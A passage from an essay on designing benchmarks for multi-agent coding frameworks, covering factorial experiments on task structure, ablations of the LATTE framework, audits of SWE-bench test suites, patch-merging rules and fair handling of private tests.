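- The width of the graph. In the narrow version, the modules form two chains of six. In the wide version, two modules each support five others. Both have ten arrows, but the best speedup for four workers is 2 in the narrow version and 3 in the wide one.
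- The number of shared interfaces that change. In the stable version, none do. In the changing version, four helper functions get a new return type. In each case, the agent on one module makes the change and the agent on another module has to call the function.
- Whether the team knows the structure at the start. In the known version, it receives a list of every dependency and interface change. In the hidden version, it gets the same information piece by piece, as agents open the modules.

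Ren, He and colleagues (2026), in *OrchBench*, provide a way to measure width. If $W$ is the work, $L$ the span and $T_k$ the completion time with $k$ workers, they define

$$k_{99} = \min\{k : T_k \le L + 0.01\,(W-L)\},$$

which is the fewest workers that achieve 99% of the possible saving in time. They divide this by the number of subtasks. The narrow library needs two workers, for a ratio of 0.17, and the wide one needs ten, for a ratio of 0.83. Their software generates graphs with a chosen size and a chosen ratio.

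The designer needs to record the interface changes separately, because an arrow from the agent who changes a helper to the agent who calls it would also alter the graph's width. Chen and colleagues mark such links as couplings, which connect subtasks that affect a shared resource without ordering them. The designer can choose four pairs of modules at random and use the same pairs in both graphs.

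The designer will usually have to plant the couplings. *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026) notes that good software keeps its modules fairly independent, so small coding tasks rarely have strong interactions between different agents' parts. That study used robots instead, because robots belonging to different agents can collide. All four planted changes should be of the same kind, since Xia and colleagues found that agents handled a new return type better than a new required argument.

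### Reading the results

Suppose one framework attempts all eight versions. The success rates in this table are invented.

| Graph | Interfaces | Structure known | Structure hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Stable | 90% | 80% |
| Narrow | Four change | 80% | 70% |
| Wide | Stable | 90% | 80% |
| Wide | Four change | 60% | 50% |

The main effect of a factor is the average of the four versions with one setting minus the average of the four with the other. Changing the interfaces lowers the average from 85% to 65%, so its main effect is −20 points. Hiding the structure and widening the graph each lower the average from 80% to 70%.

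The figure for width is misleading by itself. Widening the graph makes no difference while the interfaces are stable, and costs 20 points when they change. Put another way, the interface changes cost 10 points in the narrow graph and 30 in the wide one. The difference, 20 points, is the interaction between width and interface changes. (Some textbooks halve this figure.)

A designer who changed only one factor at a time would miss this interaction. Starting from the easiest version, at 90%, they would find that widening the graph does not change the score and that each of the other two changes lowers it by 10 points. They would expect 70% with all three changes, but the table shows 50%.

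*MAS-Orchestra* (Ke, Ming and colleagues, 2026) generates maths problems from dependency graphs, with a separate set for each structural feature, such as the length of the longest chain or the number of independent parts. The sets show how teams respond to each feature, but not how two features interact. Some sets also grade intermediate answers while others grade only the final ones, so a difference between sets could come from either the structure or the grading. Teams using a weak model beat a single agent on most sets, though not on long chains, but most of this advantage disappeared with a stronger model. A designer should therefore also repeat the whole experiment with more than one model.

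To compare frameworks, the designer runs each on all eight versions. A framework that keeps work consistent should show a smaller drop in success rate when interfaces change, and one that replans well should show a smaller drop when the structure is hidden. A framework that works in parallel should finish the wide version much sooner than the narrow one, so the designer needs to record times as well as success rates.

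### More agents at once, more pairs that can conflict

Width and interface changes are likely to interact, because adding agents creates more pairs that can conflict when a shared interface changes. Two agents working at the same time form one pair, five form ten, and $n$ form $n(n-1)/2$. If each pair has an independent 5% chance of a conflict, two agents avoid conflict 95% of the time and five agents only about 60% of the time. If no shared interface changes, the chance of a conflict is zero for a team of any size.

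The twelve-module library has 66 possible pairs of modules. When four workers finish as fast as possible, work overlaps on six of those pairs in the narrow version and 14 in the wide one. A randomly placed interface change is therefore more than twice as likely in the wide version as in the narrow one to involve two modules that agents are writing at the same time.

Merge conflicts can grow more slowly than the number of pairs of agents. In scripted runs for *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, $n$ agents rewrote the same file and produced $n-1$ merge conflicts, or four for a team of five. That is the expected count if the first change merges cleanly and each later one conflicts with what is already there.

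An experiment by Khatua and colleagues on 46 tasks also fits slower growth. Success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If every pair had the same independent chance of failure, the two-agent result would imply 32% success for three agents and 10% for four. If each additional agent added one independent chance of failure instead, it would imply 47% and 32%, much closer to the actual results. But each agent in this benchmark normally builds its own feature, so the larger teams probably had more to get right. If all failures came from individual features, success would have fallen only to 57% and 47%, so the extra features probably don't explain the whole drop.

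*Tracking State Footprints* measured the conflicts more directly, with replanning switched off. It tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on four coding tasks and averaged the results over five runs. It counted stale reads, in which an agent relies on something a teammate has changed, and premature reads, in which an agent uses a teammate's output before it is finished. Both became more common as the work became more parallel.

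One task is to remove an outdated argument from Django. An agent deletes the argument and its stored value. Another agent then updates a different part of the code, where a debugging routine still reads that value. The second agent starts at the right time according to the plan, but the plan doesn't record that the second agent's code needs the deleted value. The combined code therefore fails its tests even though both agents completed their subtasks.

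More violations didn't always mean more failures. On the easiest task, the description contained the important dependencies, and agents repaired earlier faults even without coordination, finishing up to 2.4 times as fast. On two other tasks, the planning model wrote defective plans for every arrangement, so those results are weak evidence of how parallel work affects correctness. Opus's plans also had fewer subtasks than Haiku's and led to fewer violations. A factorial design avoids confounding the planning model with the number of subtasks by keeping the number of modules the same.

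On the Django task, the researchers also supplied a plan written by a person. Agents succeeded when they worked one at a time. When they worked in parallel, in the order the plan required, they took about 40% less time but got the wrong result. The researchers then gave the failed plan back to the planning model, which added the missing dependencies. The repaired plan succeeded and was 1.23 times as fast as working one at a time.

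However, the repair depended on information from the failed run. If the sequential run takes 100 minutes, the failed run takes about 60 and the repaired run about 81, for a total of about 141. Parallel work saves time if the team already knows the dependencies, but not if it has to discover them by failing and starting again. The effect of width can therefore also depend on whether the team knows the structure.

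The value of a coordination method may also depend on how many agents are working at once. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* tested warnings about teammates' edits in nine scripted scenarios. The warnings prevented conflicting edits when agents worked in sequence but not when they worked at the same time, because the agents had already made the edits by the time the warnings arrived. A comparison that used only narrow graphs, where few agents can work at once, would therefore overstate the value of such warnings.

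### What LATTE's static graph shows

Mieczkowski and colleagues included the static graph as an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a system to see what that part contributes.

| Task | LATTE | Static graph | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 96% | 88% | 8 |
| Debugging | 100% | 44% | 56 |
| Library extension | 40% | 40% | 0 |

The researchers explain the zero by pointing out that the team knows the library's structure in advance, so a good first plan leaves little to discover. This is plausible, but the static version lost much more than the ability to revise the plan:

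- Idle workers could no longer claim ready subtasks.
- The lead could no longer take a subtask back from a stalled worker and reassign it.
- The lead could no longer order a second agent to check finished work.
- The software no longer added a repair subtask when tests failed.

The software also ran all four workers in every round, even when some had nothing to do. On the library, where the plan should hardly need revising, the static team still took 3.4 minutes instead of 2.1 and used 43% more tokens. Some of the extra time and tokens probably came from these other changes.

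The workers' instructions were also wrong for the static version. If tests were failing, the instructions still told workers to add a repair subtask and not to mark their own subtask as complete, but these workers could not add subtasks. Suppose the plan makes the repair of the doubling function depend on the repair of the mean. A worker fixes the mean, but the doubling test still fails because the doubling function has its own bug. If the worker follows the instructions, the mean subtask stays open and the doubling subtask never becomes ready.

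This problem would mostly affect debugging, where the public tests keep failing until the last bug is fixed. Debugging is also where the gap was largest. Counting how often workers' requests to add subtasks were refused would help show how much the mistake mattered.

The 56 points therefore measure the combined effect of all these changes. The benefit of replanning alone could be larger than 56 points, because one of the other changes might have helped the static team.

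### Ablations that would isolate replanning

The two versions should start from the same plan. In the study, the static lead's first plan had more than twice as many subtasks as LATTE's, so the teams differed before any revision was possible. A designer could have the lead write one complete plan, then give it to both a team that can revise it and a team that can't.

| Version | What changes from the full version | What the comparison measures |
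|---|---|---|
| Frozen plan | Nobody can add, drop or reorder subtasks | Revising the plan |
| No self-assignment | The lead assigns every subtask | Workers claiming their own work |
| No reassignment | A stalled worker keeps its subtask | Recovery from stalled workers |
| No checking | The lead can't order a second look | Verification |
| No automatic repair | Failed tests don't trigger a repair subtask | The repair rule |
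| Everything removed | All five changes together | The whole package |

Checks and automatic repairs are awkward because they add subtasks to the graph. The designer can reserve a fixed number of slots for them in every plan and have the software fill the slots by the same rule for both teams. A team with a frozen plan can still repair a broken function this way, but can't choose a different kind of work. Each version's instructions should mention only the actions that agents can take. Running the last version with both the original and the corrected instructions would show how much the mistake affected the results.

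*HTN-Orchestrate* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a good model for testing properties separately. Its framework waits for earlier results before dividing up later work, rebuilds a plan that has failed, and can assign several agents to one subtask. The paper tests the contribution of each feature separately, on questions that require web research. The first two features are both forms of replanning, but a framework may do one well and the other badly. For example, a team that fills in a small first plan as results arrive, as LATTE does, might still be slow to abandon a plan that isn't working.

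### The replanning effect

Even the frozen-plan comparison can pick up benefits that have nothing to do with hidden structure. For example, a team that can revise its plan can also correct careless mistakes in it. To remove these benefits, the designer runs both teams on two versions of the same task, one that hides the structure and one that reveals it at the start. If $A$ is the success rate, the replanning effect is

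$$R = (A_{\text{revisable}} - A_{\text{frozen}})_{\text{hidden}} - (A_{\text{revisable}} - A_{\text{frozen}})_{\text{revealed}}.$$

It is the gain from revising the plan when the structure is hidden, minus the same gain when it is revealed. These numbers are also invented:

| | Structure hidden | Structure revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Revisable plan | 80% | 90% |
| Frozen plan | 50% | 85% |
| Gain from revising | 30 points | 5 points |

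The replanning effect is 25 points. The subtraction works only if the other benefits are about equally large in both versions. The subtraction can also mislead if both teams score close to 100% when they know the structure, because the gain can then be only a few points.

The gain with revealed structure may be negative. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) argues for static graphs when the structure is known, because changes during a run can introduce inconsistencies and circular dependencies. If the frozen team in the example scored 95% with the structure revealed, that gain would be −5 points and the replanning effect would rise to 35, even though the revisable team did no better. The designer should therefore report both gains and the effect.

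LATTE's published scores aren't enough to calculate this figure. Subtracting the library task's gap of 0 from the debugging task's gap of 56 wouldn't give it, because the two tasks also differ in subject, difficulty, length and access to the tests.

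## Whether a private test suite scores what the task asked for

LATTE's data-analysis and library teams never see the tests used to grade them. Designers hide tests because an agent that can read a test can write code that gives the right answer only in that case. Published tests can also end up in the text that companies use to train models, so a later model may reproduce the answers from its training data instead of working them out.

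When the tests are hidden, the team has only the task description to work from. A private suite may fail work that does what the description asks, or pass work that doesn't. The team can't notice or dispute either mistake, so the designer has to find them before the comparison starts.

### What changed when an agent could see the hidden tests

ParallACT provides the most direct evidence of how much hiding the tests matters. Mediratta and colleagues gave a single agent both requirements of each pair, first without the tests and then with them. Claude Opus 4.8's success rose from 62% to 98% on contradictory pairs (from 31 to 49 of 50) and from 86% to 100% on complementary pairs (from 30 to 35 of 35). The open-weight models improved from 60% to 96% on contradictory pairs and from 72% to 97% on complementary ones. With the tests, Opus also used 26% fewer tokens on contradictory pairs and 46%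 fewer on complementary ones.

So almost none of the original failures were beyond the model's ability. The researchers read Opus's failed runs and found that in 92% of the single agent's failures (about 22 of 24), the code differed from what the tests required. For example, the agent put logic in the wrong function or chose a different function signature or return value.

There are two main explanations for this. The description may have left out details that the tests rely on, in which case some of the "wrong" code was a reasonable answer to the request. Or the details may have been in the description, or easy to infer from the surrounding code, and the agent made ordinary mistakes that it could correct once it had feedback. The researchers favour the second explanation and call the mistakes failures of competence. The experiment can't show which is right, because the agent could both read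 the tests and run them. It could also have fitted its code to the test cases.

Requirement A and its tests come from SWE-Bench Pro, while requirement B and its tests were new and written together. When two Opus agents worked separately on the contradictory pairs, access to the tests raised agent A's success on its own tests from 68% to 98%, but agent B's only from 92% to 98%. For the open-weight models, the average gains were 20 points for A and 13 for B. We'd expect A to gain more if the SWE-Bench Pro descriptions left out more details, but requirement A may simply be harder.

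A revision of SWE-Bench Pro appeared while the researchers were building ParallACT, and they based contradictory pairs on both versions. Without the tests, the open-weight models solved 72% of the pairs based on the original release and 43% of those based on the revision. With the tests, they solved 96% of both. The newer pairs were therefore not too hard for the models, but we can't tell from these results whether the tests helped by supplying information or feedback.

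An experiment with four conditions could separate the explanations.

| The agent receives | Unstated details | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| The description | No | No |
| The description and a list of every unstated detail that the tests rely on | Yes | No |
| The description and public tests of what it states | No | Yes |
| The description and the hidden tests | Yes | Yes |

Someone who has seen only the description should write the public tests, so that the tests can't reveal anything else. If the list alone raises success from 62% to 95%, the description was incomplete. If the public tests alone produce the same rise, the agent mostly needed feedback. The designer should grade all four conditions on further hidden cases, so that an agent gains nothing by fitting its code to the tests it has seen.

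### Too strict and too lenient in the same benchmark

Two of ParallACT's published examples show how easily these faults arise, even in tests that researchers have checked by hand.

In the Vuls pair, the integration test compares the program's output with an exact list of three labels for a network switch. The requirements describe the labels but don't give an order. Unless the program sorts its output, a team that returned the right labels in a different order would fail. Sorting both lists before comparing them would fix this. It would also still catch a duplicate hardware label, which a careless merge could produce and which a test that only checked for each label's presence would miss.

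The Ansible pair, which combines a ban on accented names with an option for dotted names, has the opposite problem. No test in the combined suite uses a name with both an accent and a dot. A team could apply the new rules to ordinary names and the old rules to each part of a dotted name. The function would then pass every test but still accept foo.křížek, which the two requirements together rule out. A suite that measures consistency needs at least one input whose correct result depends on both agents' changes.

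### Audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-bench (2023) takes its tasks from the history of open-source projects. The agent gets the text of a reported issue, and the grader runs tests from the pull request that fixed it. A developer wrote those tests to check one solution, so they can easily depend on choices that aren't stated in the issue. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems to remove such tasks, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

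Many faults survived. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its older model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4%, or 82 tasks:

- In 49 tasks, the tests enforced particular implementation details. One task asks pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to use type hints in its diagrams. The tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a correct solution with another name fails immediately.
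- In 26 tasks, the tests checked features that the description didn't request. One pull request for the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues in the same function. The description covers one of them and the tests cover all three.
- The other seven tasks had miscellaneous problems.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a model had trouble with. If every other task were sound, the 82 flawed tasks would make up 16% of the benchmark.

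Strict tests also reward a model for remembering the original fix. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter called edit_only that the description doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2 added it after recalling that Django had introduced a parameter with that name in about the right version. This matters less when all the teams being compared run on the same model, since they share the same memory, but it can still raise all their scores and hide a fault in the tests.

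To prevent these problems, a professional engineer reviewed every task in SWE-Bench Pro, clarified the description and removed ambiguous tests, according to the paper's conference summary. OpenAI recommended the benchmark in February 2026. A day later, the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 random tasks, which relied on Claude for at least some of the analysis. It found that many tests were too lenient. In a task from the forum software NodeBB, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply one. Another test, from the feature-management tool flipt, would fail a correct solution because it expected "3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4" to be false.

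*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for two separate reviews. In one, investigator agents examined the tasks and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the public tasks). In the other, five human engineers reviewed each task, and 249 were judged broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

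The two reviews disagreed most about lenient tests, which were the most common label among the engineers for 9.4% of the benchmark and among the agents for 4.1%. Even the higher figure may be too low, because the filter looked partly at how attempts had failed, and a lenient test produces passes that nobody has a reason to investigate. That may be why lenient tests were more prominent in the random sample of 100.

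Datacurve, which makes a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, counted wrong verdicts instead of broken tasks. ProPakistani's *New Benchmark Ends Competition Among Leading AI Models* (2026) reports that Datacurve used 30 random tasks from each benchmark and three runs with each of ten model configurations. SWE-Bench Pro's tests gave the wrong verdict in about a third of the trials Datacurve reviewed, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. Datacurve benefits from this result. The figure also does not confirm OpenAI's 30%, because a broken task can still produce the right verdict on many attempts.

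Mediratta and colleagues report that the later revision removed nine of the 80 tasks they had used from the original release. Of the other 71, it changed the tests in 31 and only the wording in 37. In three flipt tasks, the original reference solution fails the new tests. Scores on the two versions therefore aren't comparable, and a study should state which version it used.

### How wrong verdicts affect a comparison

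If $s$ is the share of a team's submissions that really do what the task asked, $f$ is the share of good submissions that the tests reject, and $g$ is the share of bad submissions that they accept, the reported success rate is

$$s(1-f) + (1-s)g.$$

Suppose a test suite rejects a fraction $f$ of good work and accepts a fraction $g$ of bad work. If both rates are the same for two teams, the reported gap between the teams' success rates is the true gap multiplied by $1-f-g$. For example, if $f$ is 20% and $g$ is 10%, teams with true success rates of 80% and 60% have reported rates of 66% and 52%, so a gap of 20 points shrinks to 14. The ranking is still right, but the designer needs more trials to detect the difference.

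Errors in the test suite can change the ranking if they affect some teams more than others. A test that requires a function name the task didn't state might favor a team whose lead tends to choose conventional names. A test that passes incomplete work helps whichever team leaves the most unfinished.

### The tie in LATTE's library task

The private suite for LATTE's library task produced these scores, averaged over both models.

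| Team | Score | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LATTE | 40% | 2 |
| Static graph | 40% | 2 |
| Leaderless | 27% | 2 |
| Leader and workers | 23% | 2 |
| MetaGPT | 6% | 4 |

The score is probably the average share of tests passed, because the standard errors are too small for all-or-nothing grades. With 20 all-or-nothing trials and a 40% chance of success in each, the standard error would be about 11 points, not 2. A standard error of 2 over 20 trials also implies that individual LATTE trials typically fell within about 9 points of the average, so the team failed more than half of the suite quite consistently.

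Mieczkowski and colleagues attribute the tie to a good first plan. That could explain why the two scores are equal, but not why both are as low as 40%. The tests may have capped both scores. If 60% of the tests relied on details that no team could infer, a perfect team would score 40%, and the leaderless team's 27% would be about two-thirds of the attainable score.

Edge cases are a likely source of such details, because the researchers say the suite tests them along with common outputs, and descriptions often don't say how to handle them. If a document is empty, for instance, a summariser could reasonably return an empty string, return nothing or raise an error. A test that accepts only one of these is too strict unless the description or the existing code shows which is expected.

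Another possible explanation is that both teams ran on the same two models, which may have misread the same instructions or made the same programming mistakes. The teams may also have failed different tests and both averaged 40% by chance. The published averages don't distinguish these possibilities, but results for each test would help. If LATTE and the static graph failed the same tests in nearly every trial, the designer should compare those tests with the task description. If different tests failed each time, a shared limit is unlikely.

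Giving one agent the hidden tests, as in ParallACT, would also help. If its score stayed near 40%, either the task is too hard for the model or the suite contains tests that no solution can pass. If its score rose to nearly 100%, the four-condition experiment could show whether the agent had needed information or feedback.

### MetaGPT's misplaced files

Misplaced files explain at least part of MetaGPT's 6%, because even a good keyword module earns no credit in the wrong folder. They may also have lowered its debugging score. MetaGPT misplaces files because each of its agents works from the previous agent's documents instead of the task's own directory.

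MetaGPT's larger standard error fits this explanation. For example, if 18 trials scored zero and two scored 60%, the average would be 6% and the standard error 4 points. Many other combinations would give the same figures, but relative to their low average, MetaGPT's scores must have varied much more than LATTE's.

Penalising a team for putting files in the wrong place is reasonable, since a user would have to move them, but it makes the 6% a misleading measure of how well a pipeline coordinates programmers. The designer can report a second score after a script has moved each misplaced file to its expected location, using the same rule for every team. If MetaGPT's score rose from 6% to 30%, file locations would have caused most of its deficit, whereas no change would mean the code itself was at fault.

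A public check that every team could run before submitting can prevent the problem. It would confirm that each required file exists and that each required function accepts the right arguments, without testing whether the answers are correct.

### Grading findings that nobody planted

In LATTE's data-analysis task, the tests for the direction of each planted property can reject a correct answer because of its wording. A team may write that satisfaction has a positive relationship with staying, while the grader checks for a negative relationship with leaving. These are the same finding, so the grader has to accept either.

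The suite also gives no credit for other true findings. A team that discovers a real difference in salary between departments gets the same score as one that doesn't. The published description of the suite doesn't mention a penalty for false findings either, so a team might do well by reporting everything it can calculate. Eight columns form 28 pairs. If 20 of them are unrelated, testing each at the usual 5% significance level will produce one false finding on average, which the team could report along with the three planted properties without losing points.

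Because the records are simulated, the designer can check findings that nobody planted. The simulator that produced the 400 records can produce another 100,000 by the same rules, and real relationships will reappear in the larger sample, unlike most coincidences. The grader could then report both the share of planted properties that the team found and the share of its reported findings that held up.

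For this to work automatically, each finding needs a fixed format that gives, for example, the columns involved, the direction and the approximate size. The description should also specify whether the team is describing these 400 employees or drawing conclusions about a larger workforce, because a pattern that disappears in the new sample may still accurately describe the original table. A limit on the number of findings would make the team choose the important ones.

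### Validating the suite

Running the reference solution against the private tests is necessary, but it is a weak check because it shows only that one solution passes. If the solution and the tests share a mistake, as may have happened in the flipt task, the solution still passes and both look correct.

| Fault | Example | Check that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The test relies on an unstated detail | get_annotation in pylint | Run independent correct solutions |
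| The test covers a different request | Three SymPy issues, one of them described | Trace each test to the description |
| The test misses what the task asked for | NodeBB registration without an email | Run a solution that lacks the feature |
| The expected answer is wrong | "Is not one of" in flipt | Work out the answer from the description |
| The result depends on the date | A test that requires the year 2025 | Run the suite with a different date |

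The last example comes from Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* repository, whose maintainers removed some outdated tests in February.

The designer should trace each test to the sentence in the description, or the existing code, that determines its expected result. If there isn't one, the designer should add a sentence or delete the test. In the Ansible pair, the rejection of křížek traces to the rule against non-ASCII characters, and the rejection of .foo traces to an example in requirement B. The designer should also look for sentences that no test covers, a check that would have exposed the NodeBB fault.

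Benchmark designers should run the private tests on several independent correct solutions. People and models who have seen only the task description should write the solutions, and reviewers who haven't seen the tests should decide which are correct. If a correct solution fails, that suggests a test is too strict or the description is incomplete. If a test rejects a share $r$ of valid solutions, at least one of $n$ independent valid solutions will fail it with probability $1-(1-r)^n$. Five solutions have an 83% chance of exposing a test that rejects 30% of valid work, but only a 41% chance if it rejects 10%. The chance is lower if all five come from the same model, because they probably share habits such as how they name functions.

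**The designer can check the test suite by running solutions that are wrong on purpose.** One way is to remove one required feature at a time from the reference solution and check that at least one test fails. For a team benchmark, some of the wrong solutions should contain two parts that work separately but disagree, such as the Ansible function that applies different rules to dotted names. ProgramBench, in which agents rebuild a program they can run but not read, uses a simpler check. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* explains that every test must pass on the original program and fail on a dummy one. This removes tests that even a dummy program would pass, but a half-finished program might still pass all the others.

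Benchmark designers should repeat the checks in the final environment. When Mediratta and colleagues reran the reference solutions for their 80 original SWE-Bench Pro tasks, five failed their own tests because of problems with the environment, so no team could have earned a fair score on those tasks.

The task description should give the file locations, function names, arguments, return types and error behaviour that the tests rely on. The test inputs and expected answers can stay private. For example, a team building a summariser would know that an empty document should return an empty string, but not which documents the grader will use.

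Task descriptions can also specify too much. Some SWE-Bench Pro descriptions contain many implementation details that no test checks, which *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* calls "requirements inflation". Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* avoids long specifications by having a validation agent follow experts' instructions to write tests that fit each submitted solution. This lets teams choose their own function names, but different teams may face different tests, so a comparison of frameworks would need evidence that those tests are equally demanding.

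Another option is to let agents run the original program to discover behaviour that the task leaves unstated, as ProgramBench does. The four leading agents in its study used 23–34% of their actions for this. A team extending a library could similarly be allowed to run a finished version, but it would then spend part of its time investigating that version instead of building its own.

In a team benchmark, a complete specification can also remove the coordination that the designer wants to measure. If the description fixes the format the tokenizer uses to pass words to the keyword module, the agents writing those modules don't need to agree on one. The designer can instead specify only the functions that the tests call and let the team decide how the modules connect. In the LATTE library, that would mean testing mainly through the pipeline and testing single modules only for behaviour that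 the description specifies. A team could then choose any format that both modules handle, but a mismatch between them would produce a wrong final answer.

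## Running private tests on a team's merged work

Even a sound test suite can give a misleading score if the grader runs it on the wrong version of the code or if some teams see more test results than others. When each agent works on its own copy of a codebase, the run ends with several patches. The grader needs a single program to test, so the designer has to decide how to combine the patches.

### Three ways to combine two patches

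Mediratta and colleagues combined each pair of patches in ParallACT in three ways, a procedure they took from Khatua and colleagues:

- Concatenation applies both agents' edits to the original code.
- A git merge treats the patches as two branches from the same starting point, and fails if git reports a conflict.
- Reconciliation passes any conflict to a language model that specialises in resolving them.

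A pair passed if any of the three resulting programs passed the tests. The table gives the percentage of pairs that passed with each method, for agents unaware of each other and for agents that exchanged messages at checkpoints through separate inboxes.

| Agents | Pairs | Concatenation | Git merge | Reconciliation | Any method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, unaware | Contradictory | 10 | 14 | 16 | 16 |
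| Opus, checkpoints | Contradictory | 22 | 22 | 32 | 32 |
| Opus, unaware | Complementary | 51 | 54 | 54 | 57 |
| Opus, checkpoints | Complementary | 63 | 69 | 77 | 77 |
| Open-weight, unaware | Contradictory | 7 | 9 | 19 | 19 |
| Open-weight, checkpoints | Contradictory | 10 | 14 | 28 | 28 |
| Open-weight, unaware | Complementary | 41 | 44 | 52 | 53 |
| Open-weight, checkpoints | Complementary | 51 | 55 | 62 | 64 |

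On contradictory pairs, reconciliation about doubled the open-weight models' success rate compared with a git merge. For Opus, it turned failure into success on one of the 50 contradictory pairs when the agents were unaware of each other and on five when they used checkpoints, but neither gain is statistically significant. Better merging didn't make up for the lack of coordination. The open-weight models succeeded on at most 28% of contradictory pairs when they worked in parallel without seeing each other's requirements, less than half their success rate with a single hand-off.

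### Counting a run as passed if any method works

This rule measures whether some later merging step could have produced a working program. It gives a useful upper bound, but a user couldn't reliably match it, because the grader uses the private tests to choose between the three programs. With unaware Opus agents, 18 of the 35 complementary pairs passed with concatenation, and the same 19 passed with git merge and with reconciliation. One pair passed only with concatenation, so the rule counts 20 successes, one more than any single method.

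The merge method also affects how useful communication appears. On contradictory pairs, Opus agents with checkpoints did 8 points better than unaware agents when git merged their work, but 16 points better when success under any merge method counted. Perhaps agents that have exchanged messages leave conflicts that are easier to resolve. The numbers are small, though, since the 16-point gap is the difference between eight pairs and sixteen.

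The rule gives parallel agents three chances to pass, while a single agent with both requirements gets one. In ParallACT this strengthens the main result, since the parallel agents did much worse despite the extra chances. If the scores were closer, the extra chances could change which framework ranked first.

If a framework merges its agents' work itself, the grader should test the program that the framework submits, because merging is part of what the benchmark compares. LATTE's agents, for example, edit shared files, so there are no separate patches to combine. For frameworks that leave separate patches, the designer should choose one merging method before the trials and use it throughout. A git merge, with a model to resolve conflicts, is a reasonable choice. Results for the other methods can appear alongside the main score.

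### How STALE first found false interference

The grader should also run the same tests on every version of the code that it compares. Xia and colleagues initially didn't do this in STALE, so they found interference that wasn't there. They tested each patch only on its own task's tests, but tested the merged code on both tasks' tests. If a patch by itself broke one of the other task's tests, the failure showed up only after the merge and looked like interference.

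Suppose two agents change a service that looks up prices. Patch A adds discounts. Patch B adds a second currency, but it also mistakenly makes the service return a price of zero for an unknown product instead of raising an error. Tests 1 and 2 belong to A's task, and test 3 belongs to B's.

| Test | A alone | B alone | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Discount | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 2. Unknown product | Pass | Fail | Fail |
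| 3. Second currency | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The original procedure would run tests 1 and 2 on patch A and test 3 on patch B, and all would pass. It would then run all three on the merged code, where test 2 fails. The merge would seem to have caused the failure, so the interference count would be 1.

Running all three tests on every version shows that patch B fails test 2 by itself, so the count falls to 0. The team should still lose marks for the mistake, but combining the patches didn't cause it. Tests 1 and 3 also fail with the other agent's patch, but only because that version doesn't have the feature.

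The agents also caused false interference by editing test files. The grader adds the hidden tests to the project's existing test files, and an agent's edits could prevent it from doing so consistently. For instance, the grader might be able to add the hidden tests to patch A's version of a file but not to the merged version, so tests that passed before the merge would appear to fail after it.

Xia and colleagues now discard the agents' edits to test files, add the hidden tests, and run the combined suite in every condition. They also merge the same patches they tested separately, so a difference between two runs of an agent can't be mistaken for interference. After they corrected the grading, nearly all the apparent interference disappeared, leaving the single case in 834 runs.

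Unreliable tests can cause the same error even when the suites match. Suppose a suite has 1,000 tests, each of which fails at random once in 1,000 runs. On average, about one test per comparison will pass on both patches and fail on the merged code by chance. The designer can rerun any test that fails only after the merge and count the failure only if it happens again. This would reduce false cases to about one in every 1,000 comparisons.

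### Giving every team the same test results

In two of the five LATTE teams, the leader-and-workers team and the leaderless team, the software added the latest test output to every agent's context at the start of each round. Mieczkowski and colleagues describe different arrangements for the other three.

| Team | Test results during the run |
|---|---|
| Leader and workers | Every agent gets the latest output each round, and workers can also run tests |
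| Leaderless | Every agent gets the latest output each round and can also run tests |
| LATTE | Agents run tests when they choose, and a failure can add a repair subtask automatically |
| Static graph | Agents run tests when they choose, with no automatic repair subtask |
| MetaGPT | One agent writes and runs its own tests, for up to five rounds |

The debugging task's tests are public, so no team saw anything it wasn't supposed to see. But an agent that automatically receives the results doesn't have to decide when to run the tests, which may help it. It also has more text to process. Sending 1,000 tokens of output to five agents in each of 20 rounds adds 100,000 tokens, not counting old output that the agents reread. The leaderless team used 565,000 more tokens than LATTE on this task, and some of that gap may come from how the software delivered test results.

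The data-analysis and library tasks raise a more serious question, because their graders used private tests. The leader-and-workers and leaderless teams received test output on these tasks, but the paper doesn't say which tests produced it. It also doesn't identify "the test suite" that the software ran after each round to detect success. If the output came from the private suite, the tests were private for only some of the teams. It may instead have come from the agents' own tests, which the library task encouraged them to write.

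Judging by the scores, the private results didn't leak, or didn't help much. In ParallACT, a single agent with the hidden tests solved nearly every pair, whereas these two teams scored 23% and 27% on the library. If the two teams saw the private results, LATTE's 40% is more impressive, since it did better with less information. Neither argument settles whether the results leaked, but a log of which tests produced each result would have.

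A designer can avoid the problem by giving every team the same command, which runs the same public tests on the team's current combined code and reports the results in the same way. The software should send results automatically either to every team or to none. If a framework responds to test results automatically, as LATTE does with its repair subtasks, it should respond only to public tests.

The private suite shouldn't decide when a run ends, because a team whose run stops as soon as the private tests pass doesn't have to judge whether it has finished. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) excluded Commit0, a benchmark in which agents build a library from scratch, because its agents can run the tests that determine their score. The researchers instead used ProgramBench and a similar benchmark, NL2Repo, which both hide their tests, and used the hidden tests to track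 each program's score every few minutes. A designer can do this on copies of the code, as long as the results never reach the agents.

### Complete tasks or a share of the tests

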